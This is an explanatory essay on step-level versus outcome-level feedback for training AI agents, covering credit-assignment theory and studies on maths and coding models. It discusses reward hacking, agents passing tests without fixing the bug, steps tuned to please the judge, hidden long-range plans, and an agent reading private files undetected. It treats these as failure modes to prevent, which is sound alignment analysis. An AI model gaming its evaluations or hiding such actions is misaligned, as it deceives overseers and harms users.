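# Complete feedback in AI alignment: the case for evaluating every action, and where it fails

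## What it means to evaluate every action

Complete feedback is a proposal for training AI systems in which trainers judge everything the system does, instead of giving it one score at the end. It comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers want. Some supporters care mostly about efficiency, since a learner with more information should need fewer attempts. Others care about safety, because a system scored only on results may achieve them in ways nobody would have approved.

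Most of the discussion takes place within reinforcement learning, where a system acts, receives a number (the reward) for how well it did, and adjusts to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Nobody shows it the right answer, so the method suits tasks where people can recognise success more easily than they can demonstrate it, such as repairing a program.

### A repair in 20 steps

Suppose a company has a program that prints invoices, and a customer reports that it charges tax twice when an invoice has a discount. A coding agent (a language model that can run commands on a computer) gets the report and the code, and works in 20 steps. In the first six, it lists files, opens some and searches for "discount". It corrects the faulty line at step 12, breaks a neighbouring function while tidying it at step 15, and submits the program at step 20. The trainers then run tests that the agent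 never saw. One test fails, so the whole attempt scores 0. It would have scored 1 if every test had passed.

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) describes this kind of training in terms that apply to reinforcement learning generally. An action is one command, such as opening a file or replacing some lines. After each action the agent receives an observation, which here is whatever the computer prints in reply. The agent can't see the computer's full state, so it must choose each action from the record of actions and observations so far. The record of a finished attempt is called a trajectory. The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the record. For a coding agent, the policy is the language model, and training changes it. The reward is 0 at every step before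 the last, and the reward at the last step depends on the test results.

*CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this pass-every-test score the standard recipe for software agents, so the example is close to ordinary practice.

The agent did its job at step 12 and spoiled it at step 15, but a score of 0 for the whole attempt doesn't show either. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions, or which parts of a system, were responsible for a result. In *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), the alignment researcher Abram Demski defines it a little more broadly, as the problem of turning feedback into a better strategy. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) still lists reliable credit for intermediate actions as a central challenge for language agents.

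One common method barely tries. Golubev and colleagues have the agent attempt each task ten times and compare the ten scores. If *r* is the score of one attempt, *m* the average of the ten and *σ* their standard deviation, then, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the attempt has an "advantage" of

(*r* − *m*) / *σ*

If three of the ten attempts pass, *m* is 0.3 and *σ* is about 0.46, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.5 and each failing one about −0.65. The training algorithm applies that single number to every token (roughly, a word fragment) the model wrote during the attempt. In a failing attempt, the correct repair at step 12 therefore gets the same negative weight as the blunder at step 15. In a passing attempt, the aimless searching at the start is reinforced as much as the repair. If all ten attempts fail, every advantage is 0 and the task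 contributes nothing to training.

This crude method works because good actions turn up in successful attempts more often than bad ones do, so over many attempts the errors tend to cancel. Demski accepts that the whole family of methods works this way, though with much noisier estimates and assuming that the learner keeps meeting similar situations. Golubev and colleagues used the method to raise an openly released model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, from about 20% after a preliminary round of training to 39%.

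Twenty steps is fairly short for an agent run. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, gives a range of 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one setup where runs averaged about 64. In a run that long, a single wrong call at turn 3 can cause dozens of sound later actions to receive the same penalty. In *SWE-Master* (2026), around 20% of attempts ran out of budget and scored zero regardless of their progress, and training eventually collapsed. Part of the developers' fix was to force the agent to submit whatever it had.

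### Step feedback and outcome feedback

Outcome feedback is a single score for a whole attempt, given at the end. Step feedback, which much of the literature calls process supervision, is a judgement on each action as the agent takes it. The judge may be a person, a program or a learned model. A learned model trained to score steps is called a process reward model.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, define the two by the data that the trainer ends up with. Write *s* for a situation, *a* for an action and *r* for a score. Step feedback on the invoice repair yields

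*s*₁, *a*₁, *r*₁, *s*₂, *a*₂, *r*₂, …, *s*₂₀, *a*₂₀, *r*₂₀

and outcome feedback yields

*s*₁, *a*₁, *s*₂, *a*₂, …, *s*₂₀, *a*₂₀, *R*, where *R* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*₂₀.

The equation for *R* holds trivially for the coding agent if the first 19 scores are all 0 and the last one is the test result. If a judge instead scores each step on its merits, the equation becomes an assumption, because twenty reasonable-looking scores may not add up to the test result.

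The trainers could make the outcome score more detailed by replacing pass-or-fail with the fraction of tests passed, so that a program that passes 97 of 100 tests earns 0.97. But that is still one number for twenty steps, and it can be misleading. Xu and colleagues point out that most of the tests for a typical task check old behaviour and pass before the agent has changed anything, so an agent that does nothing may still get a high score.

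CodeLift goes part of the way towards step feedback. When the agent stops to test its own work, CodeLift copies the current code and runs the trainers' hidden tests on the copy. If the results have changed since the last copy, the actions in between receive their own score. An agent that tested itself at step 13, before the mishap at step 15, could keep credit for the repair. However, the wasted searches in those 13 steps would still receive the same score as the repair.

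A step's score could measure whether the step is correct, how sensible it looks to an experienced programmer, or how much it raises the chance of passing. Zhang warns against lumping such quantities together as "credit" and defines one of them exactly. To score the edit at step 12, an evaluator restores the computer and the agent to their condition just before the edit, has the agent make the edit, and lets it continue to the end. The evaluator repeats this many times, then does the same with another action in place of the edit. The credit for the edit is the difference between the two average final scores. If 60% of the continuations pass after the edit, and 35% pass when the agent rereads the file instead, the edit earns 0.25. The credit would be different with another substitute, so the evaluator has to choose one and state which it was.

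### What "complete" can cover

Complete feedback evaluates everything of a given kind, and people have meant at least three kinds: the steps the agent took, the options it had, and the parts of the system.

A judge that scores every step taken gives the invoice repair 20 scores. It marks down the tidying at step 15, so the learner no longer has to guess where the attempt went wrong. But the learner still has no information on what it should have done instead. Running the tests or submitting at once might have been the best move, but the judge scored neither. Demski makes this point about learning to act in general. Even a learner that matches every reward to the right action does not observe what a different action would have earned, so it cannot tell whether a score of 0.6 is good or bad.

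Judging every option closes that gap. In learning theory, a learner with full-information feedback observes the score of every available option, while a learner with bandit feedback observes only the score of the option it chose (the name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits"). *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that a bandit learner cannot directly assess an action it has not tried, so it must keep balancing trying uncertain actions against repeating the best one it knows. Forecasters don't face this trade-off, because someone who gave rain a 30% chance can work out the next day how every other forecast would have scored.

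If the coding agent had five options at each of its 20 steps, evaluating every option along the path it took would require 100 scores. The formal definition of full information requires far more. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) describes the common kinds of feedback for tasks with several steps. Aggregate bandit feedback, the least informative, gives only the total score for the attempt. Ordinary bandit feedback gives a score for each step on the path. Full information covers every action in every situation, including situations the agent never reached. Five options at each of 20 steps make 5²⁰ possible sequences, about 95 trillion, and a real coding agent can type any command. At that scale, full information is an assumption in a theorem or an ideal that a trainer approximates by scoring a short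 list of alternatives.

Scoring every option at every step includes scoring the step taken. But the options can also be whole attempts. If the trainers test five finished repairs, the learner gets a result for each repair but no scores for the steps within it.

In 2024 Demski gave "complete feedback" a different meaning, which is that the trainer can give feedback on any part of the system, including the hypotheses inside it. A hypothesis in this sense is a candidate rule that predicts or acts, and that gains or loses influence through feedback. The coding agent might contain two such rules, one to repair the fault in the customer's report and the other to do whatever makes the tests pass. On the invoice task both rules might choose the same 20 commands. If they also rank the five options at every step in the same order, scores for actions raise or lower both rules together, no matter how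 many scores the judge gives. With complete feedback in Demski's sense, the trainer could mark down only the rule about passing tests. Nobody has a list of the rules inside a large neural network, so for now this is more a standard for judging training methods than a procedure.

A trainer with access to every hypothesis in the agent might still look at step 12 and ignore the other nineteen steps.

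### The argument in outline

The case for complete feedback consists of four claims, each more ambitious than the one before.

1. More judgements make learning easier, because the learner has less to guess about which actions mattered.
2. Judging steps lets people approve the way the agent reaches a result as well as the result. An agent that silenced the customer's complaint by deleting the tax calculation would lose marks at the step where it did so.
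3. If an action earns only the judge's approval of that action, the agent gains nothing from a step whose real purpose is a payoff ten steps later. The training no longer rewards hidden long-range plans.
4. Trainers who can give feedback on anything in the system can rule out bad hypotheses that would otherwise survive behind good behaviour.

These claims rest on different kinds of completeness. Scoring either steps or options can make learning easier. Approving the agent's methods requires scores for the steps it took. The claim about hidden plans requires those scores too, and training must not give an action credit for the scores of later actions. Ruling out hypotheses requires the access to the whole system that Demski has in mind. Accepting that step feedback speeds up learning therefore gives no reason to accept the claim about hypotheses.

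Critics can raise four objections to evaluating every action. The most obvious is that it takes more work, since a judge has to assess 20 actions in the invoice repair, while running the tests gives a single verdict. An agent trained on step scores may also learn to produce steps that look good to the judge instead of steps that help. The third objection is that the judge has limited information. Whoever reviews the tidying at step 15 may not know that another part of the program depends on the function. Finally, a judge can approve all 20 steps and the company can still get a program that charges the wrong tax, because steps that look right individually can produce a wrong result together.

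## Why more feedback should make learning easier: the theory

The theory starts from two gaps that Demski describes in *The Credit Assignment Problem*. A learner often doesn't know which of its actions earned the reward, or what another action would have earned. For example, the board of a company that made $100,000 this quarter can't tell which of the chief executive's decisions brought the money in. It also can't tell whether a better chief executive would have made $200,000, so it doesn't know whether to pay a bonus or look for a replacement.

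Matching rewards to actions is an old problem. In the 1970s the computer scientist John Holland began work on learning systems made of many small rules. A rule that produced a good output received credit and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated it. Some rules soon became parasites, gaining credit by activating useful rules while contributing nothing themselves. Another group of researchers gave up on rewarding individual rules and judged each set of rules as a whole, which amounts to outcome feedback.

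A common modern remedy is to train two parts of the system at once: a critic, which learns to predict how well things will turn out, and an actor, which learns which actions to take. If the critic's forecast rises after an action, the action was probably good. Demski suspects that learning to act always needs some kind of predictor, though he labels this part of the essay conjecture. He also finds the arrangement unsatisfying, because the critic needs protection from the actor it grades.

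Complete feedback is a more direct remedy, in which a judge supplies the missing scores. How much this speeds up learning varies enormously from task to task.

### Twenty coin flips

Suppose an attempt consists of 20 actions, each of which adds 1 to the score or subtracts 1, and the learner sees only the total. To find out whether its third action helps, it takes that action in every trial, while the contributions of the other 19 vary at random, like coin flips. Each of those contributions has a variance of 1, so their sum has a variance of 19, or a standard deviation of about 4.4. This makes the third action's contribution of 1 hard to detect in the total.

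Averaging over *n* trials reduces the standard error to √(19/*n*), so the learner needs 19 trials to bring it down to 1. After 19 trials, a learner that goes by the sign of the average will still mistake a helpful action for a harmful one about 16% of the time. Getting that below 3% takes about 76 trials. With step feedback, the learner sees the action's exact contribution after one trial.

An attempt with *H* actions needs *H* − 1 trials for the same standard error, so the number of trials grows linearly with the attempt's length. This increase is inconvenient but manageable, and it quantifies the extra noise that Demski expects when a learner credits every earlier action with the reward.

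Averaging also wastes information in the totals. It treats the other 19 contributions as noise, which is right only if they are coin flips. Suppose instead that each contribution depends on what the agent did, so that, for example, opening the right file always adds 1 and tidying always subtracts 1. The agent has a record of its actions, so each total gives an equation whose unknowns are the contributions. With 20 kinds of action, 20 sufficiently varied attempts are enough to solve for all of them.

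### When totals are enough

Jia and colleagues prove a general version of this. They start with attempts from an older policy, each with only a total score. Using half of the attempts, they search a class of candidate reward functions for the one whose step scores add up most closely to the recorded totals. They then use that function to score every step in the other half. Any training method that requires step feedback can then use the scored half.

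Their first theorem bounds the error that this introduces. Let *J*(*π*) be the true average total of a policy *π*, and *Ĵ*(*π*) the average total according to the fitted step scores. There are *n* attempts of *H* steps each and *M* candidate reward functions. The theorem assumes that the true reward function is one of the candidates and that every total lies between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every policy *π* satisfies

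|*Ĵ*(*π*) − *J*(*π*)| ≲ √( *H*³ · *C*(*π*) · ln(*M*/*δ*) / *n* )

where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". Doubling the length of an attempt means collecting eight times as many attempts for the same guarantee, which is polynomial growth and, by the standards of learning theory, tolerable.

The important quantity is the coverage coefficient, *C*(*π*). It is the largest ratio, over all steps, situations and actions, of how often the new policy *π* reaches that situation and takes that action to how often the old policy did. If the new policy reruns the tests straight after an edit in 30% of attempts, and the old one did so in 3%, the ratio for that action is 10. If the old policy never did it, the ratio is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee, which is reasonable, since the data contain no information about it.

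Learning from step feedback depends on the same coverage coefficient, which is the basis for the claim that outcome feedback is no harder "up to polynomial factors". Previous analyses had suggested that outcome feedback was much harder, because they compared how often the old and new policies produce whole attempts. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions at random at each of 20 steps, and the new one always takes the first. If the situation is just the step number, each ratio in the coverage coefficient is 2. But the old policy produced the new policy's full sequence only once in 2²⁰ attempts, so the ratio for whole attempts is about a million.

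The fitted scores could be 0.5 too high in the first half of every attempt and 0.5 too low in the second half, and the totals would still match. A new policy that combined the halves differently might then get a badly wrong forecast. The proof rules out such a forecast by looking at situations that many attempts pass through. Suppose the recorded attempts reach a situation by route A or B and leave it by route C or D. If the totals fit for A–C and B–C, the errors on A and B must be about equal, because each cancels the same error on C. By the same reasoning, the errors on C and D must be about equal, so the errors also cancel in new combinations. This works only if the description of the situation contains everything that matters for what happens next (the "Markov property") and the old policy visited the situation often enough.

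Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how many extra attempts outcome feedback requires. They let each step score lie between 0 and 1 and ask how many attempts a learner needs to come within *ε* of the best policy's total. Given good coverage, outcome feedback takes on the order of *H*⁴/*ε*² attempts, and they prove that no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. This is a factor of *H* more than step feedback takes. The hard cases in their proof have only two actions and no randomness in how one situation leads to the next, so the extra attempts don't go into exploration. They are needed because outcome feedback combines *H* scores into one number, much as in the coin example.

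Both groups prove similar results for a judge who only says which of two attempts was better, instead of giving each a total score. In Jia and colleagues' bound, however, the constant grows exponentially with the range of possible scores.

### Step scores made from results

A trainer who can replay an attempt from the middle can also compute step scores from outcomes by running repeated continuations, as in Zhang's definition of credit. A fixed "reference policy" chooses the actions in those continuations. Jia and colleagues show that the choice of which number to use as the step's score matters a great deal.

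Scoring each action by its Q-value, the average final result after that action, can teach an agent the wrong plan if it is trained to maximise the sum of the scores. Consider a task with two steps, and a reference policy that chooses at random. At the first step, a cautious option leads to a final result of 0.8 whatever the agent does next. A bold option leads to a choice between one action that earns 1 and another that earns 0. The best plan is to be bold and then choose the action that earns 1. But the Q-values along the cautious path are 0.8 and 0.8, which add up to 1.6, while those along the best path are 0.5 and 1, which add up to 1.5. The agent would therefore learn to be cautious.

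The better choice is the "advantage", which is the Q-value minus the reference policy's average result from the same situation. At the start, that average is 0.65. The cautious path now earns 0.15 and then 0, while the best path earns −0.15 and then 0.5, for a total of 0.35, so the two are ranked correctly. This works in general because the advantages over an attempt add up, on average, to the new policy's average result minus the reference policy's. Since the reference policy's result is fixed, the policy that maximises the total advantage also maximises the average result. Jia and colleagues prove that this holds for any reference policy, even a bad one, as long as the advantage estimates are accurate enough in the situations that matter.

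This is a more precise form of the idea behind the critic, that an action is good if it raises the expected result. But the best first move scores −0.15, because the reference policy would probably have wasted it. The agent learns to make that move only if it also counts the 0.5 that follows.

### When totals are not enough

In the results so far, learning without step scores takes more data by a modest factor. But in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) construct a task with only two steps where it takes exponentially more.

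The agent has to find a hidden direction in a space with *d* dimensions. It picks a direction from a long list, and *x* measures how closely its pick matches the hidden one, with *x* = 1 for a perfect match. On average, the two steps then earn

first step: (1 + *x* + *bonus*) / 3

second step: (1 − *x*) / 3

In one version of the task, the bonus is 1/3 for the hidden direction and 0 for everything else on the list. With step feedback, the agent can use the second score to guide its next attempt, because that score alone shows how close it came. Existing algorithms need about *d*²/*ε*² attempts to get within *ε* of the best possible score.

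With outcome feedback, the agent sees the sum, and *x* cancels out. Every wrong pick earns 2/3 on average and the right one earns 7/9, so the agent can't tell a near miss from a distant one. It can only try the directions on the list one by one. In 100 dimensions, the list can contain about 640 million directions that are far enough apart for this to work, while *d*² is only 10,000.

The example refutes the idea that outcome feedback is always about as good as feedback on every step, but the informative parts of two real scores are unlikely to cancel exactly. Ren and Xie analyse a more realistic case, in which each step either succeeds or fails and the attempt scores 1 only if every step succeeds. Here, any learner working from a fixed set of outcomes may need on the order of 2^*H* attempts, even if coverage is good and the situations follow one another predictably.

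A combination lock with 20 two-position dials illustrates the problem. If the lock opens only when every dial is right, random attempts will open it about once in a million tries, and each failure rules out only one combination. If a display showed the number of correct dials, someone could find the combination in about 20 tries by changing one dial at a time. If each correct dial clicked, one try would be enough to find the combination, since any dial that didn't click must be in the wrong position. The display corresponds to the kind of total that Jia and colleagues assume, and the clicks correspond to step feedback.

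The invoice repair is somewhere between the lock and the display. One broken function makes the whole attempt fail, as one wrong dial does. But the agent can open the wrong file without harm and undo a bad edit, and many different sequences of 20 commands would pass the tests. Ren and Xie find a middle range in which outcome feedback remains workable, as long as the rule for combining the step scores preserves enough of the differences between those scores.

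### How far back can a result be traced?

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026), a single-author preprint, considers how much a final result can reveal about one step. The theory covers both factory lines and AI systems, where an inspector may see that the end product is defective but not know which stage caused the defect.

We can reduce each situation to an abstract state, such as "on track" or "off track", and compare two hypotheses about some step *t*: the agent did it properly, or it made a mistake. Everything after step *t* works the same way under both hypotheses. Right after step *t*, the agent is more likely to be off track if it made a mistake, but this difference fades with every further step because later steps sometimes repair bad work and sometimes spoil good work.

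The contraction rate *η* is the largest share of the difference that can remain after one step. Emadi measures the difference with the χ²-divergence, which adds up the squared gaps between two probability distributions, giving more weight to gaps at rare outcomes. For a two-state process that switches states with probability *p* at each step, *η* = (1 − 2*p*)². A 4% chance of switching gives a rate of about 0.85.

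If the difference immediately after step *t* is Δ², the difference in the final results is at most *η*^(*H* − *t*) · Δ². The number of results needed to tell the two hypotheses apart is therefore at least about

1 / (*η*^(*H* − *t*) · Δ²)

which grows exponentially with the distance between the step and the end. Turned around, the formula gives a critical horizon. With *n* results, nobody can reliably judge a step that lies further from the end than

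ln(*n*Δ²) / ln(1/*η*)

With a contraction rate of 0.85, a signal strength Δ² of 0.2 and 10,000 results, this comes to about 47 steps. At a rate of 0.90, it would be 72. Collecting more data barely helps. At a rate of 0.85, doubling the number of results to 20,000 extends the horizon by about four steps. Repeated attempts at the same task can add even less information, because they tend to share errors. Emadi calculates that if their results have a correlation of 0.2, 500 attempts carry as much information as five independent ones.

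The invoice repair would be safe at these values. A mistake at the first of 20 steps still affects the outcome enough that the formula's minimum is only about 110 results. For a mistake 100 steps before the end, the minimum is about 57 million, and the ordinary agent tasks in Zhang's survey include runs of more than 100 turns.

However, the 47-step figure is not a sound basis for planning a training run, because the contraction rate of 0.85 is an assumption from an example about semiconductor manufacturing. Emadi's simulations matched the predicted decay and horizon almost perfectly, but the simulated chains had the assumed structure built in, so the match is better evidence for the algebra than for how real agents behave. The decay also disappears if different states always lead to different successors, because *η* is then 1. A language model's text has this property, since each new word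 is added to the existing text and different texts therefore stay different. Emadi's answer is that a judge evaluates the meaning of the text, and that different wordings with the same meaning lead to overlapping continuations. This is plausible, but it makes the size of *η* depend on how one sorts texts by meaning.

### Why the theorems don't contradict each other

The theorems have different assumptions and guarantees, so they can all be true even though they seem to show that outcome feedback is nearly as good as step feedback, exponentially worse, and useless beyond a certain distance.

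Coverage explains the conflict between the results of Jia and colleagues and those of Chen and colleagues. In the task with the hidden direction, each first move leads to a different situation. However past attempts are distributed over the 640 million directions, at least one direction appears in at most one in 640 million attempts. If that direction is the right one, the coverage coefficient is at least 640 million, and the guarantee for outcome feedback still holds but is useless. Step feedback avoids this problem because the second score varies smoothly with the direction, so the agent can learn about directions it has never tried. Adding the two scores, as outcome feedback does, destroys that pattern. Chen and colleagues also find that when coverage is good, outcome feedback does nearly as well as step feedback, even for an agent that collects its own data.

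The lock breaks a different assumption, because its result is not a sum of separate contributions from the dials. It can be written as a sum by giving every dial a score of 0 except the last, which scores 1 if the lock opens, but the description of the situation at the last dial must then include whether all the earlier ones were right. Random attempts reach the last dial with all the earlier ones right, and then set it correctly, about once in a million tries, so the coverage coefficient is about a million.

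The same thing happens to a language model whose "situation" is the full text so far. Jia and colleagues, discussing one popular training method, point out that the favourable coefficient then essentially turns back into the ratio for whole attempts. The theorem therefore gives little reassurance about language models such as the coding agent from the invoice example, which chooses each command based on its full record. Outcome feedback may still work for such agents, because a neural network generalises between two records that differ by one file name, while the coefficient treats them as unrelated. Golubev and colleagues nearly doubled their agent's success rate using outcome scores.

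Emadi also argues that in long processes where every step may fail, the coverage coefficient grows exponentially and the equivalence no longer holds. That may be true of some long processes, but it doesn't fit the two-state example. If a process keeps switching between "on track" and "off track", even a modest amount of data contains plenty of both states, so coverage is good, yet the trace of an early mistake still fades exponentially.

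A better explanation is that the theorems concern different goals. Jia and colleagues guarantee a policy whose final results are nearly as good as possible. Emadi asks whether anyone can tell from final results alone that a particular step was wrong. If later steps remove nearly every trace of an early mistake, the mistake hardly affects the result, so a learner can miss it and still have a nearly optimal policy. At a contraction rate of 0.85, a mistake 100 steps before the end changes the chance of success by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

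A trainer who cares only about results might therefore not worry about the critical horizon. The horizon would also grow during training, because as the agent handles the late steps more reliably, they obscure less of the evidence about earlier steps. If the chance of switching between the two states fell from 4% to 1%, the contraction rate would rise to about 0.96 and the horizon would grow from about 47 steps to about 188. A trainer who cares how the agent behaves along the way is in a worse position, because an agent that reads a customer's private files at step 3 may leave no trace of it in the test results.

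### What the other options would have earned

Step feedback does not close Demski's second gap. Learning theorists have measured how much this gap hinders learning in a simple setting, where the learner chooses among the same *K* options in each of *T* rounds and every option has a score between 0 and 1 in each round. They usually measure performance by regret, the total score of the best single option minus the learner's total.

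Hedge is a standard algorithm for full-information feedback. Every option starts with a weight of 1, and the learner picks options with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round it sees all *K* scores and multiplies each option's weight by *e*^(*λg*), where *g* is the option's score and *λ* is a small number that controls the speed of learning. Good options soon hold most of the weight. The expected regret is at most of order √(*T* ln *K*), even if an opponent who knows the algorithm chooses the scores.

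The bandit version, EXP3, updates its weights in the same way but receives only the score of the option it picked. It estimates that option's score by dividing the observed score by the probability of having picked the option, and it sets the estimates for all other options to 0. If an option has a 1% chance of selection and would score 0.6, its estimate is 60 in about one round in a hundred and 0 in the rest. These estimates average to the true score of 0.6, but they vary so much that the learner needs many rounds to smooth them out. EXP3's regret bound is of order √(*TK* ln *K*).

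With 100 options and 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constants, Hedge's regret bound is about 215, or 0.02 per round, and EXP3's is about 2,146, or 0.21 per round. The bounds differ by a factor of √*K*, which is 10 here. Because the per-round bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds, EXP3 would need a million rounds to match Hedge's guarantee after 10,000. A better bandit algorithm can't close the gap, because every bandit learner has a worst-case regret of at least order √(*TK*).

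The gap also widens as the number of options grows. Going from 100 options to 10,000 raises Hedge's bound by about 40%. EXP3's bound rises to more than 30,000, which exceeds the maximum possible regret over 10,000 rounds, so it guarantees nothing. A coding agent can type practically any command, but unlike either algorithm, it can generalise from one command to similar ones.

In tasks with several steps, ignorance about one's own actions and ignorance about the alternatives can reinforce each other. Chen and colleagues give a small example. An agent takes a first step that makes no difference, then chooses left or right. It has two theories about the scores:

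| | First step | Then left | Then right | Total with left | Total with right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 (true) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Theory 2 (false) | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Suppose the agent starts out believing the false theory. It goes right and receives a total of 0.39, as predicted. The true theory predicts the same total, so the agent has no reason to change its mind. It goes right forever and never discovers that going left would have earned 0.40. The agent would discover its error immediately if it saw the total for going left, or if it received a separate score for the first step, which would be 0.20 instead of 0.

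Chen and colleagues' algorithm avoids the trap without either kind of extra feedback. Among the theories that fit the data, it selects the one that predicts the highest total, so it acts on the true theory long enough to try going left. A learner can therefore get some of the benefit of complete feedback by exploring more intelligently.

### Fewer attempts, but not always fewer judgements

All these comparisons count attempts or rounds, not judgements. In the version of the coin example where the contributions depend on the actions, a learner can find 20 contributions from the totals of 20 attempts or from 20 step scores in one attempt. Hedge uses 100 scores in each of 10,000 rounds, a million in total, which is also the number EXP3 needs for the same average regret. In these well-behaved cases, complete feedback reduces the number of attempts but not the number of judgements. That helps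 if attempts are hard to run and judgements are easy to make, but it may not help if a person has to make the judgements. A trainer can also judge only some of the steps, and Emadi uses the decay formula to calculate how far apart these checkpoints can be.

The lock is different, because 20 clicks replace about a million attempts to open it. Training is most like the lock when the agent is still bad at the task. If the agent gets each of 20 essential steps right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, and outcome feedback gives it almost nothing to learn from. At 90% per step, it succeeds in 12% of attempts. At 99%, it succeeds in 82%, and a failure is then fairly informative. So the theoretical case for judging every step is strongest for long tasks that the agent almost never completes, and weakens as the agent improves.

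All these results also assume that the scores are unbiased. Jia and colleagues take each step score to be the true reward. Chen and colleagues allow noise but require the scores to be right on average. Averaging removes random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose one option is really worth 0.60 and another 0.55, but the judge always scores the second at 0.65. After 10,000 rounds with 100 options, the bandit learner's guarantee of 0.21 per round is far too loose to separate the two. Hedge's guarantee of 0.02 is tight enough to ensure that it favours the option the judge prefers, so the learner with complete feedback would settle on the wrong option first.

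## What step feedback has done for language models

Researchers have compared step and outcome feedback on language models since 2022, first on school mathematics and later on agent tasks that take dozens of steps. The results are mixed, partly because some experiments used the feedback to train a model and others used it to choose among finished answers.

### School arithmetic

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first comprehensive comparison. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, and a 70-billion-parameter model that wrote its solutions line by line, with each line counted as a step.

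The outcome-trained model began with five worked examples in its prompt. It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers trained it on those with the right final answer, then repeated the process. The process-trained model learned to imitate complete human-written solutions. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to a problem and gave the most common answer. The outcome-trained model got 23.5% of the problems wrong and the process-trained model 22.3%, although the outcome-trained model had needed only the final answer to each training problem (one to four tokens) instead of a full solution of hundreds of tokens.

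The reasoning behind the correct answers differed more. Human raters checked 200 correctly answered problems per model and found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions, compared with 11.4% of the other model's. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The outcome-trained model wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the correct answer, 12.

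The raters often disagreed, so these percentages are rough, but the outcome-trained model does worse whether a faulty step needs one rejection or two. If a step counts as faulty only when both raters rejected it, the rates are 7.9% for the outcome-trained model and 4.8% for the other. If one rejection is enough, they are 31.7% and 18.0%.

However, this comparison also pits trial and error against imitation, and imitating a good solution is different from having one's own steps judged. Another part of the study comes closer to testing step feedback. Raters marked the first major mistake in 1,560 of the model's solutions, and the researchers used the resulting 9,856 step labels to train a process reward model. They also trained an outcome reward model to predict after every step whether the solution would end in the right answer. They then used each reward model to train the imitation model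 further. With the process reward model, the imitation model proposed 96 candidates for each next step and continued from the one with the highest score, so the reward model scored alternatives as well as the step taken.

The two versions had almost the same error rates. The policy trained with the process reward model got 12.9% of answers wrong and used faulty reasoning in 3.8% of its correct ones. With the outcome reward model, the figures were 12.7% and 3.4%.

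This is probably because the outcome reward model had learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the right-or-wrong labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the final answer to check it. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

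### 800,000 human labels

The following year, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), from OpenAI, repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback. The models were built on GPT-4, and the problems came from MATH, a set of competition-style problems. People labelled each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous steps, such as valid but unhelpful ones. The resulting dataset has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

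When choosing solutions to label, the researchers favoured those with a wrong final answer but a high score from their current reward model, because the model must have scored at least one step in each incorrectly. In a smaller experiment, labels chosen this way were about 2.6 times as efficient as labels on randomly chosen solutions.

They also used labels only up to the first mistake. For a correct solution, step labels then give no more information than a verdict on the whole solution, and for a wrong one they add only the location of the first error. So even this famous example of step feedback isn't complete in the strict sense, because it doesn't evaluate the steps after that error.

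Lightman and colleagues kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and did not train it on the labels. It wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. A reward model picked one solution per problem, and a program checked that solution's answer. The process reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct, and the solution's score was the product of those probabilities. Ten steps at 0.98 give a score of 0.82, but if one of the ten is at 0.3 instead, the score falls to 0.25.

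The process reward model's choices were right 78.2% of the time. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and it fell further behind the process reward model as the number of solutions to choose from grew. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

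The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a fairer test with smaller models. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers to label the same solutions in two ways, step by step and as a whole. They made a third set of labels by checking the final answers. The reward model trained on step labels performed best at every amount of data. Training on the large model's whole-solution labels also worked better than training on answer checks, because an answer check accepts solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

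This is good evidence that step labels produce a better judge. By design, the study did not test whether a better judge produces a better model.

### DeepSeek goes back to the answer

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to reason without feedback on its individual steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the model, R1-Zero, which learned through reinforcement learning alone. It made 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewarded only a correct final answer and the required layout. The training algorithm then compared the 16 scores, as Golubev and colleagues did with their ten.

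R1-Zero's success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its solutions became longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although DeepSeek attached no reward to either habit. DeepSeek had deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

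DeepSeek had also tried process reward models and gave three reasons for dropping them:

- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and labels from people don't scale.
- A learned process reward model invites reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up takes extra computation and complicates the whole procedure.

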